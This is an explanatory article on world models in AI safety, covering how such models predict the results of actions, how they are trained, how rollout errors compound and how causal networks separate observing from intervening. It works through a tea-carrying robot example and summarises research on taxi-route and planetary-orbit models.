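# World models for predicting the outcomes of actions in AI safety

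## What a world model is and what safety asks of it

A world model predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. Engineers write some world models by hand, from equations or lists of causes and effects. Most recent ones are neural networks that learn from recordings of what followed earlier actions. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use world models to predict what an action will do before they take it. People who work on AI safety are interested in them because a system that can predict the result of an action has a chance to reject a harmful one before anyone gets hurt.

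The phrase "world model" has competing meanings. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that a world model enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines this narrower sense more exactly by three properties: the model takes an action as an input, it can run forward many steps on its own output, and something downstream uses its predictions to make a decision. A weather forecast helps people decide what to wear, but it is not a world model in this sense because it doesn't take the user's actions as an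 input.

### Basic terms

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of hot tea across a room. A person standing in its path is about to step aside, either to the left or to the right. The robot can pass on the left, pass on the right, or wait.

The *state* is how things are, including where the robot, the person and the cup are, how fast each is moving, and how hot the tea is. An *observation* is the part of the state that the sensors measure, here through a camera image and wheel sensor readings. The camera may miss a child behind the sofa. An *action* is what the robot does next.

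The *transition probability*, written p(next state | state, action), is the chance of each possible next state given the present state and the action. If the robot passes on the left, the person might step left into the robot with probability 0.5 or right and out of the way with probability 0.5. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. Since no sensor shows the whole state, a learned model usually works from a summary of it. One network, the encoder, turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state z, and another predicts the next z. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field's safety research, writes the full output as p(z′, o′, r, c, d | z, a). Here z′ and o′ are the next internal state and observation, r is a reward, c is a safety cost, and d marks events such as the end of the task. A model may leave out several of these.

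A *rollout* is a sequence of future states that the model predicts by running repeatedly on its own output. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence that really happened, which is useful when the two may differ. A *cost function* gives each predicted outcome a number, higher for worse outcomes. A *planner* compares candidate actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. A *policy* is a rule that goes directly from what the agent knows to an action. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward, which is cost with the sign reversed.

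In the tea example, the world model predicts the possible outcomes of each action, including the one in which the tea ends up on the person. The cost function scores how bad each outcome is. It might give 100 to a scald, 5 to late tea and 0 to tea that arrives on time. Passing on either side then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 100 = 50, while waiting has a cost of 5, so the planner chooses to wait. If the cup holds cold water and the cost function gives a splash only 6, passing has an expected cost of 3, and the planner chooses to pass even though the world model hasn't changed.

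A policy would instead turn the camera image into a motor command, without predicting an outcome that a person could inspect. After spilling enough cups, it might well have learned to wait. But it would need retraining if the task changed from tea to water, whereas a world model, as Oh points out, can serve new goals without relearning how the environment behaves.

### Simulators, video generators and value functions

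A simulator is any program that computes the next state of an environment, whether from physical equations, rules or learned components. Simulators and world models overlap. Wang and colleagues count a learned simulator as a world model if it is used to predict the consequences of decisions, but a world model may predict only a compact internal state, not a full environment to move around in. A physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, but for a learned one, an inspector has to check what data it was trained on and whether the current environment resembles that data.

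Video generators produce pixels for people to look at. World Labs calls them renderers and gives the example of a generated drone shot of a city: the buildings look flawless from above, and fall apart if one tries to drive between them. Some of these systems, such as Google's Genie 3, generate each frame in response to the user's controls, so they do take actions as input and can meet the definition above. The worry is that they optimise for looking right. A clip in which the cup glides through the person's sleeve could pass at a glance and would be worthless as a warning. (World Labs also counts systems that output actions as a kind of world model. In the terms used here, those are policies or planners.)

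A value function compresses the expected future into a single estimate of total reward or cost. For the tea robot, it might return "50" for passing on the left without showing that the 50 stands for a scald. MuZero, a DeepMind program with superhuman results in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is a borderline case between a value function and a world model. Its learned model predicts only rewards, values and promising moves, and never reconstructs the board or the screen. Wang and colleagues still class it as a world model because its search steps through predicted transitions. They also warn that a model that learns only what matters for reward may discard a fact that determines which action is safe, since two histories can differ in that fact and still be equivalent for predicting reward.

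### Three uses

In planning, the robot keeps using the model while it acts. The planner proposes candidate actions, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the cost function scores those outcomes.

An agent that learns from imagined experience uses rollouts as practice. Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents, learns its behaviour this way, inside the compressed states of its own model. This is attractive for safety because mistakes in imagined rollouts, such as spilling a hot drink, hurt nobody. But the finished policy may run without the model, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can retain the model's biases. If imagined people nearly always step right, the robot learns to pass on the left, and when it does so in a real room, there may be no prediction to examine.

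The remaining use is evaluation. Another system proposes an action or policy, and the world model predicts what would follow, so that a person or program can rank, test or reject the proposal. This use bears most directly on safety because nobody has to understand how the proposing system works. However, the world model must be somewhat independent of that system. If a robot's policy and the world model that checks it both learned from recordings of rooms without children, both may fail to account for a child behind the sofa.

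### History

World Labs traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, a psychologist who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Control engineers separately developed a similar idea, the forward model, which computes what a machine or a chemical plant will do in response to a command. From the 1970s onward, refineries ran controllers that used such a model to predict the effects of commands and choose among them. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to neural networks. As Zidan and colleagues describe it, his design gave a controller an extra module, the world model, which learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea in 2018 with a system that compressed each 64-by-64-pixel video frame into 32 numbers, learned how those numbers change over time, and trained a policy inside the resulting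 simulation before transferring it to the real task.

Interest in world models rose sharply in 2025 and 2026, partly because of LeCun. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025, holding that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. The next month he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, which later raised about $1 billion. AMI Labs says it aims to build world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data, "ignoring unpredictable details", and agents that use them to plan "subject to safety guardrails". Its intended applications include industrial control, robotics and healthcare. In an earlier talk, given while he was at Meta and transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are controllable and safe by design rather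 than through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A world model that ignores unpredictable details might, however, ignore whether a person is about to step left or right.

The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*), and World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year. According to Begeek's *World models* (2026), some startups in the field, including AMI Labs, say so little about their products that some of their own partners and suppliers do not know exactly what they are building. "Controllable and safe" is a design goal at AMI Labs, but there is no product yet that outsiders could test against it.

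### The safety case

The argument that world models could make AI safer depends on three testable claims: that harm can be foreseen, that prediction can be kept separate from goals, and that people can inspect the predictions.

A world model can predict harm only if its internal state represents the hazard, its predicted dynamics lead from the hazard to the injury, and its rollout extends far enough ahead. Accurate physics alone is therefore not enough. Longer rollouts are less reliable because errors accumulate. If a model predicts each one-second step correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, a twenty-second rollout is entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time.

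Oh separates prediction from goals, distinguishing "learning how the world works" from "deciding what to do". If the two stay separate, people can correct a bad cost function without changing the predictor, and the predictor's forecasts are not biased toward any particular result. Many successful systems combine them, however. Reward shapes what MuZero's model learns, and some newer robot systems use the same network to predict the future and choose the action, which Wang and colleagues observe blurs the line between the two jobs. Prediction may therefore be separate from goals in only some of the systems called world models.

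The argument that world models can be inspected is strongest for those with a decoder, a network that turns internal states back into images. Zidan and colleagues note that researchers can look at the imagined rollouts of Dreamer or of Ha and Schmidhuber's system, whereas an ordinary policy's knowledge is hidden in its parameters. But MuZero has no decoder, and neither do the joint-embedding models that LeCun favours, which predict lists of numbers instead of images. An overseer needs another way to interpret what these models predict.

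A robot could still be dangerous even if its world model made accurate predictions. Wang and colleagues build their survey around this gap between accurate prediction and safety, and follow an error from the sensors through the internal state, the prediction, the choice of plan and the motors to the harm itself. In their hypothetical case, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Other failures need no error in prediction. A robot can correctly predict that an action will scald someone and still take it if its cost function penalises only late deliveries. Planning can also make a model's errors worse, because a planner that searches thousands of candidate actions tends to select the ones whose outcomes the model rates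 too favourably. An error that is rare on average can then become common among the actions the robot takes.

For this reason average accuracy is a poor guide to safety, and Wang and colleagues propose asking whether an error is *decision-critical*. Let G(M) be the list of safety-relevant relations that a model M produces for a set of candidate plans: which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank, and which action is chosen. An error that changes a reference model M into M′ is decision-critical, and scores 1, if G(M) and G(M′) differ. Otherwise it scores 0. Getting the colour of the whole carpet wrong is a large error in pixels but probably scores 0. Placing the person 30 centimetres too far to the right affects far fewer pixels, but it scores 1 if it makes the left side look clear. The score depends on the planner and the situation as well as the model, so it can't be computed once and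 applied to every use of the model.

Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence for safety: tests of the model's predictions, of the resulting plans, of the robot's behavior when it carries them out, and of the whole system's performance over months of use and updates. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. A robot with a bad model can even have a clean safety record if an emergency stop keeps preventing accidents. The survey draws on 163 works, and Wang and colleagues list among its main limitations that few studies show the complete chain from a prediction to its consequence.

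## Training a model by supervised prediction

In supervised learning, a network produces an output for each input, and training adjusts the network to bring that output closer to the correct answer, called the label. Labels are often expensive because people have to write them. A world model doesn't need people to write labels because they come from recorded experience. The input is what the agent had observed and what it did, and the label is its next sensor readings. A tea robot that logs its camera, wheels and motor commands ten times a second collects 36,000 labelled examples an hour.

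In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the input as a history, h_t = (o₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), together with the chosen action a_t, and the target as the next observation, o_{t+1}. Training therefore requires recordings that include the actions. Ordinary video lacks them but is far more plentiful. A model trained on it may learn that tilted cups spill without learning which motor command tilts the cup. An inverse dynamics model, which estimates an action from the observations before and after it, can fill in some of the missing commands.

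In one training step, the program draws a batch of recorded moments, and the network uses its current parameters, which are adjustable numbers, to compute a prediction for each. A loss function compares each prediction with its label and returns a number that is larger for worse predictions. The program then calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a model might have a single parameter, its prediction of how far a person will move in the next second. If the prediction is 1.0 metre and the person moves 1.4 metres, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 and its slope is 2 × (1.0 − 1.4) = −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises to 1.08 metres. Real training repeats this for millions of parameters and many thousands of batches.

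### Squared error and log loss

Squared error, (prediction − outcome)², suits quantities such as positions and speeds. It gives large errors extra weight, so one error of two metres adds as much to the loss as four errors of one metre. A model trained this way outputs a single value, and when several outcomes are possible, that value tends towards their average, which may never occur.

For log loss, which machine-learning papers usually call cross-entropy, the model instead gives every possible outcome a probability. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 0.11 if q was 0.9, 4.6 if q was 0.01, and infinite if q was 0.

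A model minimises its expected log loss only by outputting the true probabilities. Suppose the person in the robot's path steps left with probability p = 0.7, and the model outputs q. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only where q = p. An output of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, against 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.76 for an output of 0.9. Many other losses are not minimised by the true probabilities. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 for left, 0 for right), its expected value would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so training would push the model to predict a step to the left with certainty.

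But the incentive is weak for rare events. If one pass in 1,000 ends in a scald and the model assigns it a probability of one in 10,000, the expected loss rises by only about 0.0014. Assigning the sidestep a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7 raises it by roughly a hundred times as much. Training will therefore correct modest overconfidence about sidesteps long before it corrects a tenfold underestimate of injuries.

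### What the model has to predict

The choice of target determines what the model can learn from the loss. If the target is the next camera image, the loss includes everything in view, but squared error weights all pixels equally. In a 64-by-64 frame, a child's hand that covers ten pixels makes up about 0.24% of the image, so the model may reduce its loss more by predicting the carpet better than by predicting the hand correctly.

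Tokens are entries in a fixed list of symbols, such as words, image fragments or distance bins. They suit log loss because the model can give each token a probability, but they don't record which values are close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that neighbouring bins start training with unrelated random embeddings, so the network has to learn from data that 1.99 metres is next to 2.01. The network needs more data when the bins are finer.

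A model that predicts embeddings doesn't have to predict every visual detail, but it can't predict anything its encoder has dropped. The encoder might drop an unimportant detail, such as a carpet's pattern, or an important one, such as the steam over a cup. If it gives every input the same embedding, the prediction task becomes trivial, a failure called collapse. A model that predicts only rewards may keep even less information.

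Dreamer's loss, unlike MuZero's, covers the camera image as well as the reward and the model's own next internal state. Zidan and colleagues recount how later versions of Dreamer went from simple control tasks to a wide range of domains with a single algorithm. Larger projects have since turned to pretraining models on a huge scale before applying them to any particular task. These projects include Meta's V-JEPA 2 for robot planning, DeepMind's Genie for interactive environments and NVIDIA's Cosmos for robots and other physical machines. Zhu uses the term "world-action models" for newer systems that predict and act with a single network. These models learn the joint distribution of actions and future observations, so they can also infer which action produced a result.

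### Compounding error

If each step of a rollout has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a 50-step rollout are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 100 steps, it is 37%. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% raises the chance for 50 steps to 95%.

Errors are seldom independent, though. In one-step training, every input is a real observation, but after the first mistake in a rollout, the model predicts from its own flawed output. That output is unlike anything in the training data, so the next prediction is more likely to be wrong too. Errors also cluster in particular environments. If they all occur in the one home in a hundred that has a glass door, the average accuracy per step is still 99%, but the 60% figure is wrong for every home, because rollouts are entirely right in the other 99 and useless in that one.

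Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, measured how errors grew in a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. Its mean squared error was about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ one step ahead, no larger at five steps, and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 100 steps. That is a 2,000-fold increase in squared error, or about 44-fold when the error is measured as a distance. The 100-step forecast was still useful, because assuming that the planet stays where it is gave an error about 1,000 times larger.

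Other networks diverge completely. Liu and colleagues trained one on raw coordinates with squared error, and its small early errors often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Too little noise left the rollouts unstable, and too much obscured the signal. With the right amount, squared error on coordinates worked better than log loss on bins at every dataset size. Without noise, it could do worse on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

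Multi-step training addresses the problem more directly. The program runs the model for several steps on its own output, compares each predicted state with the recording, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. The model therefore trains on the kind of input it will get in a rollout. This takes more computation, and distant steps may be too uncertain to improve the model much.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested a close relative of this method. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states linked by actions and held out some transitions that followed logically from the rest. For example, if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, and "right" always undoes "left", then "right" must lead from 1 to 2. Networks trained one step at a time fitted all their training data but predicted under 1% of the held-out transitions correctly. Networks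 trained on the same two-step paths with the middle state hidden from the input had to carry that state internally, and their accuracy on held-out transitions averaged 96% across three types of rule. But neither kind of training taught the networks that repeating an action several times returns to the start. In a further experiment, accuracy fell from 95% to 49% when a transition could only be inferred from another held-out one.

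### Actions missing from the data

Recordings of a tea robot come from operators who took care not to scald anyone, and a trial that goes badly wrong usually ends early. The actions whose outcomes matter most for safety are therefore the ones with the fewest examples. In 10,000 recorded trips at walking pace, there may be none at a run. Two models can have the same loss on every recording and disagree about whether the tea stays in the cup at a run, and further training on those recordings won't settle which is right. Nor will a test on held-out recordings, since the same careful operators made them. (Even where recordings are plentiful they can mislead, because whoever chose the actions had reasons for choosing them.)

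This gap may do little harm while the robot repeats familiar actions, but a planner also queries the model about actions nobody took, and the model returns predictions for those just as readily. Detkov and Thomson compared two planners in scanned homes, with goals whose shortest routes all crossed transitions missing from the data. One planner searched through a model trained a single step at a time and failed to reach 40% of the goals, because it followed transitions that don't exist. The other used only recorded transitions and failed on 4%. Keeping a planner close to its data is therefore a sensible precaution, but it makes routes longer and prevents the robot from considering an emergency manoeuvre no operator ever tried.

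### Next-token prediction as world modelling

A large language model starts as a network trained with log loss to predict the next token of text. This can amount to world modelling because so much text describes what people did and what happened next. Zhu observes that the same objective trains different abilities depending on where the text breaks off. After "She knocked the cup, and", the model has to predict the result of an action. After "The carpet was soaked because", it has to infer the action from the result, and after "The cup was about to fall, so she", it has to choose an action. These examples include no recorded motor commands or sensor readings, but text describes far more accidents, some of them fictional, than any robot's log does.

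Language models also show the weakness that Detkov and Thomson found in their artificial worlds. They further trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on thousands of articles about invented families. When the articles named each intermediate relative, the models answered none of the held-out questions that required combining two relations, such as who someone's grandparent was. They answered 81% when the articles omitted the intermediate relative. *WMLLM* (2026), a paper on training language models to predict before they act, similarly summarises earlier benchmarks as showing strong prediction over short horizons but limited consistency over long ones.

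Several recent methods reward language-model agents for predicting the next observation, in the hope that they will act better. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on household tasks in a text-based environment, using a model of 7 billion parameters. Rewarding the model for correct predictions raised its success rate on a single attempt from 11.5% to 37.3%. The researchers then trained another copy to predict real observations taken from the wrong moments. Its prediction accuracy fell to 27%, from the untrained model's 46%, yet it succeeded at 34.6% of tasks. Even rewards decided by a coin flip raised success to 30.4%. The trained agents compared more alternative actions and got stuck in loops less often, whatever they had learned about the environment. An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that its predictions are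 accurate, and an overseer who wants to rely on those predictions has to test them separately.

### From accurate prediction to a correct model

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

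Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and turned each ride into a sequence of the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". They trained three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. The first learned from the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, the second from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and the third from random walks through the city.

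All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then checked whether each network accepted the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, as it should on any consistent map. A true map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, the one trained on shortest routes 0.10, and the one trained on simulated traffic 0.05. The map they drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked much closer to the real city.

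They also forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

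The sequences of shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would add a detour to roughly a third of routes. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route fail. The network trained on random walks failed much less often, probably because its data were full of inefficient turns and recoveries from them, though it also had far more data. A robotics company can't easily collect such data with real robots, since a robot moving at random with hot tea could hurt people, but it could use a simulator.

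Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion that the random-walk network lacked a coherent map. They examined its internal activity instead of its routes, and could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that activity to move the taxi's represented position next to its goal, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new position. They trace its failures to losing track of the taxi's position, especially late in a long ride and far from the goal. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of one of the tests. When they strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

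Beckmann and colleagues' evidence for the random-walk network is strong, but it doesn't extend to the other two. By the same measure, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on simulated traffic. Most real recordings resemble those routes more than random walks, because people usually act with a purpose. Changing the training objective can also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the implied map came closer to the real one.

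In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law of gravity. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A program that searched for formulas to fit these outputs found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which force depended on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities. In a small additional test, three leading language models of 2025 also did poorly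 at inferring forces from ten examples, although the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

One possible explanation is that predicting an orbit doesn't require forces, since Kepler did it with ellipses decades before Newton. In simplified simulations, Liu and colleagues found that whether a network learned the ellipse or the forces depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces only roughly. With two positions, the reverse was true. The ellipse network also made more accurate long-range forecasts, so a developer who chose by prediction error would have kept it. Both descriptions are correct for undisturbed planets. But if a rocket engine pushed the planet, a network that fits an ellipse to past positions would at first keep predicting the old orbit, whereas the engine's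 force could be added to a model built on forces.

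## Causal networks and the difference between observing and acting

Causal networks are world models designed to predict what happens after a change in the process that produced the recorded data. For example, a rocket engine that pushes a planet changes the process that produced the planet's recorded positions. A robot makes a similar change when its planner starts choosing actions that human operators used to choose. The operators' reasons no longer determine the actions, so patterns that held in the training logs may no longer hold.

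Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the standard definition. A causal network consists of variables v₁, …, vₙ, a graph whose arrows run to each variable from its direct causes (its parents), and a probability rule for each variable given its parents. The arrows never form a loop. The probability of any combination of values is the product of these rules, called the network's factorisation:

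P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Three variables are enough for the tea robot: whether the room is crowded (c), how fast the robot drives (a) and whether it hits someone (y). Operators look at the room before they choose a speed, so an arrow runs from crowding to speed. Crowding and speed both affect collisions, so each has an arrow to y. The factorisation is

P(c, a, y) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(y | c, a)

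An intervention sets a variable from outside. An engineer who limits the motor so that the robot always drives slowly performs the intervention do(a = slow). The operators' rule P(a | c) then has no influence, so the arrow from crowding to speed disappears from the graph and its factor disappears from the product:

P(c, y | do(a)) = P(c) × P(y | c, a)

Adding this up over crowded and empty rooms gives the adjustment formula, which predicts the effect of the intervention:

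P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(c) × P(y | c, a)

If the engineer instead picks out the slow trips from the logs and counts collisions, the result is

P(y | a) = Σ P(c | a) × P(y | c, a)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The first uses the share of all rooms that are crowded, and the second uses the share among the rooms where operators drove at that speed.

### Why slow driving looks dangerous

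Suppose the logs contain 10,000 trips, half through crowded rooms and half through empty ones. Operators drove slowly on 90% of the trips through crowded rooms and 10% of the trips through empty ones.

| Room | Speed | Trips | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Slow | 4,500 | 450 | 10% |
| Crowded | Fast | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Empty | Slow | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Empty | Fast | 4,500 | 90 | 2% |

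Of the 5,000 slow trips, 455 (9.1%) ended in a collision, compared with 190 (3.8%) of the 5,000 fast trips. Slow driving therefore looks more than twice as dangerous, although it halves the risk in both kinds of room. The adjustment formula gives the right comparison. If the robot always drives slowly, the collision rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. If it always drives fast, the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

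Crowding is a confounder because it affects both the operators' choice of speed and the chance of a collision. A model trained with log loss to predict collisions from speed alone would converge to 9.1% and 3.8%, and training on more logs of the same kind would only bring its predictions closer to those figures. The figures are correct for trips on which operators chose the speed. But a planner that used them to choose the speed would drive fast everywhere, and the collision rate would be 11% instead of the predicted 3.8%.

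A model that receives the crowding as an input needs no correction. It learns that the risk in crowded rooms is 10% when driving slowly and 20% when driving fast, and that the risk in empty rooms is 1% and 2%, so the planner chooses to drive slowly in both. The danger therefore comes from hidden confounders. An operator may have slowed down after hearing voices through a door, when the log holds only camera images. Or the camera may have recorded the crowd but the encoder dropped that information, so the predictor never received it.

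Adjusting for a poorly measured confounder may not remove enough of the bias. Suppose a sensor correctly reports whether a room is crowded 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to speed or collisions. Among the trips where it reports a crowd, the logged collision rates are 9.8% for slow driving and 7.5% for fast driving. Always driving slowly in those rooms would give a rate of 8.2%, and always driving fast would give 16.4%.

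Engineers can avoid the problem by recording whatever the operators reacted to and adjusting for it, or by choosing the speed of each trip with a coin flip. The coin flip removes the arrow from crowding to speed in the real system, not just in the formula. Testing random speeds with hot tea near people is hard to justify, but engineers might be able to use cold water and padded dummies instead. Adjusting for every recorded variable is not safe, because it can hide the effect the engineer wants to measure. For example, if speed causes collisions by lengthening the stopping distance, comparing only trips with equal stopping distances would hide that effect.

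Adjustment can't fill gaps in the data either, so it couldn't predict the effect of driving fast through a crowd if no operator had ever done it. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) formalises this limit. It separates a model of how the environment responds to any action from a model of what happens under one particular policy, and defines when the recorded interaction doesn't cover a question.

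Extra inputs can even harm a policy trained to copy an expert, as Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their first example, a network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well in the recordings that the network learns to brake when the light is on and gives little weight to pedestrians. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked. A network trained on images without the dashboard drives better, despite having less information. The researchers reproduced the effect in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. They then trained a single policy that could work with many different sets of inputs, and used a few expert queries or trial runs to find the set that contained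 the real causes. A world model could make a similar mistake if, for example, it learned to predict collisions from an operator's hand moving towards the emergency stop. After the operator leaves, the absence of a hand no longer means that the path is safe.

### Counterfactual questions

Suppose the robot drives fast through a crowded room and hits someone. Would it have hit them if it had driven slowly? This is a counterfactual question about a single event that has already happened, and we can't answer it from the collision rates of 10% and 20%.

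Suppose each trip has a hidden number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that represents everything besides speed that affects collisions, such as where people are looking. In one world, a slow robot hits someone if u is below 0.1 and a fast robot if u is below 0.2, so half of the fast collisions would also have happened at low speed. In another world, a slow robot hits someone if u is below 0.1 and a fast robot if u is above 0.8, perhaps because some people step in front of slow robots and others fail to dodge fast ones. Driving slowly would then have prevented all the fast collisions. Both worlds have collision rates of 10% at low speed and 20% at high speed, and each trip happens at only one speed, so no experiment on collision rates could distinguish them.

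*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that even exact knowledge of the probabilities under every intervention doesn't, in general, settle counterfactual questions. Those require a structural causal model, which writes each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, such as y = f(c, a, u). The model also specifies how the same noise would affect the outcomes of different actions. To answer the question about the collision, an investigator works out which values of u fit what happened, changes the speed from fast to slow, and recomputes the outcome with those values. If the environment has no randomness, this difficulty disappears because one function gives the outcome of every action.

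A planner choosing its next action needs only interventional probabilities. An accident investigator usually needs counterfactuals as well. Some formal definitions of harm also use counterfactuals, because they compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

### What a graph offers safety work

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that prediction alone is not enough for safety assurance, the work of building justified confidence that a system will remain acceptably safe. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to answer questions about interventions, such as how safety changes when visibility gets worse, a sensor degrades or some other condition of the original tests stops holding.

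An inspector can find the variable called "crowding" in a causal network and read off its effect on collisions. If the model instead uses a list of several hundred numbers computed by an encoder, the inspector would first have to discover whether those numbers represent crowding.

The graph also makes assumptions explicit enough to test. Suppose it has no direct arrow from time of day to collisions, so the hour affects collisions only through crowding and speed. Slow trips through crowded rooms should then have the same collision rate in the morning and evening. If the rates are 7% and 13%, the graph probably lacks a variable, such as lighting. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the graph is right, because a hidden confounder can exist without changing the result of any test of this kind.

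A network can also predict the results of actions that nobody has tried. For example, even if no operator has ever asked people to leave the room before the robot enters, the network can predict that this intervention, do(c = empty), would give a slow robot a collision rate of 1%. The prediction assumes that a room people have just left behaves like one that was already empty, which a few trials could check. The network can also predict the effect of a new rule, such as driving slowly only in crowded rooms. The collision rate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, almost as low as if the robot always drove slowly, with half as many slow trips.

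If an action never appears in the data, such as carrying tea at a run, the network needs evidence about the separate steps. Engineers could measure stopping distances on an empty track, estimate from ordinary trips how suddenly people step into the robot's path, and combine the two. The result is accurate only to the extent that people behave the same way around a running robot.

### Choosing the variables and the arrows

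Someone has to choose "crowded" as a variable and define it. If a crowded room is one with at least three people, a room with one toddler counts as empty. Operators may have slowed down for toddlers, and adjusting for crowding would not remove the resulting confounding within the "empty" category.

The direction of the arrows can matter even more. Suppose that slow robots attract crowds, because people come over to take a cup, and that operators choose the speed without looking at the room. The arrow then runs from speed to crowding. The logs could still be the same, since P(a) × P(c | a) fits them as well as P(c) × P(a | c). Both give a slow trip in a crowded room a probability of 0.45. But always driving slowly would now make 90% of the rooms crowded, and its true collision rate would be 9.1%, against 3.8% for always driving fast, so reversing the arrow changes the safer choice from slow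 to fast.

In this case, a time stamp showing that the camera counted people before the robot set off would settle the matter, but recordings often lack such information. Richens and Everitt note that even unlimited data on two variables generally can't show which one causes the other without further assumptions. Data from a changed environment may reveal the direction. If something external alters crowding and the operators' speeds change as a result, crowding affects speed.

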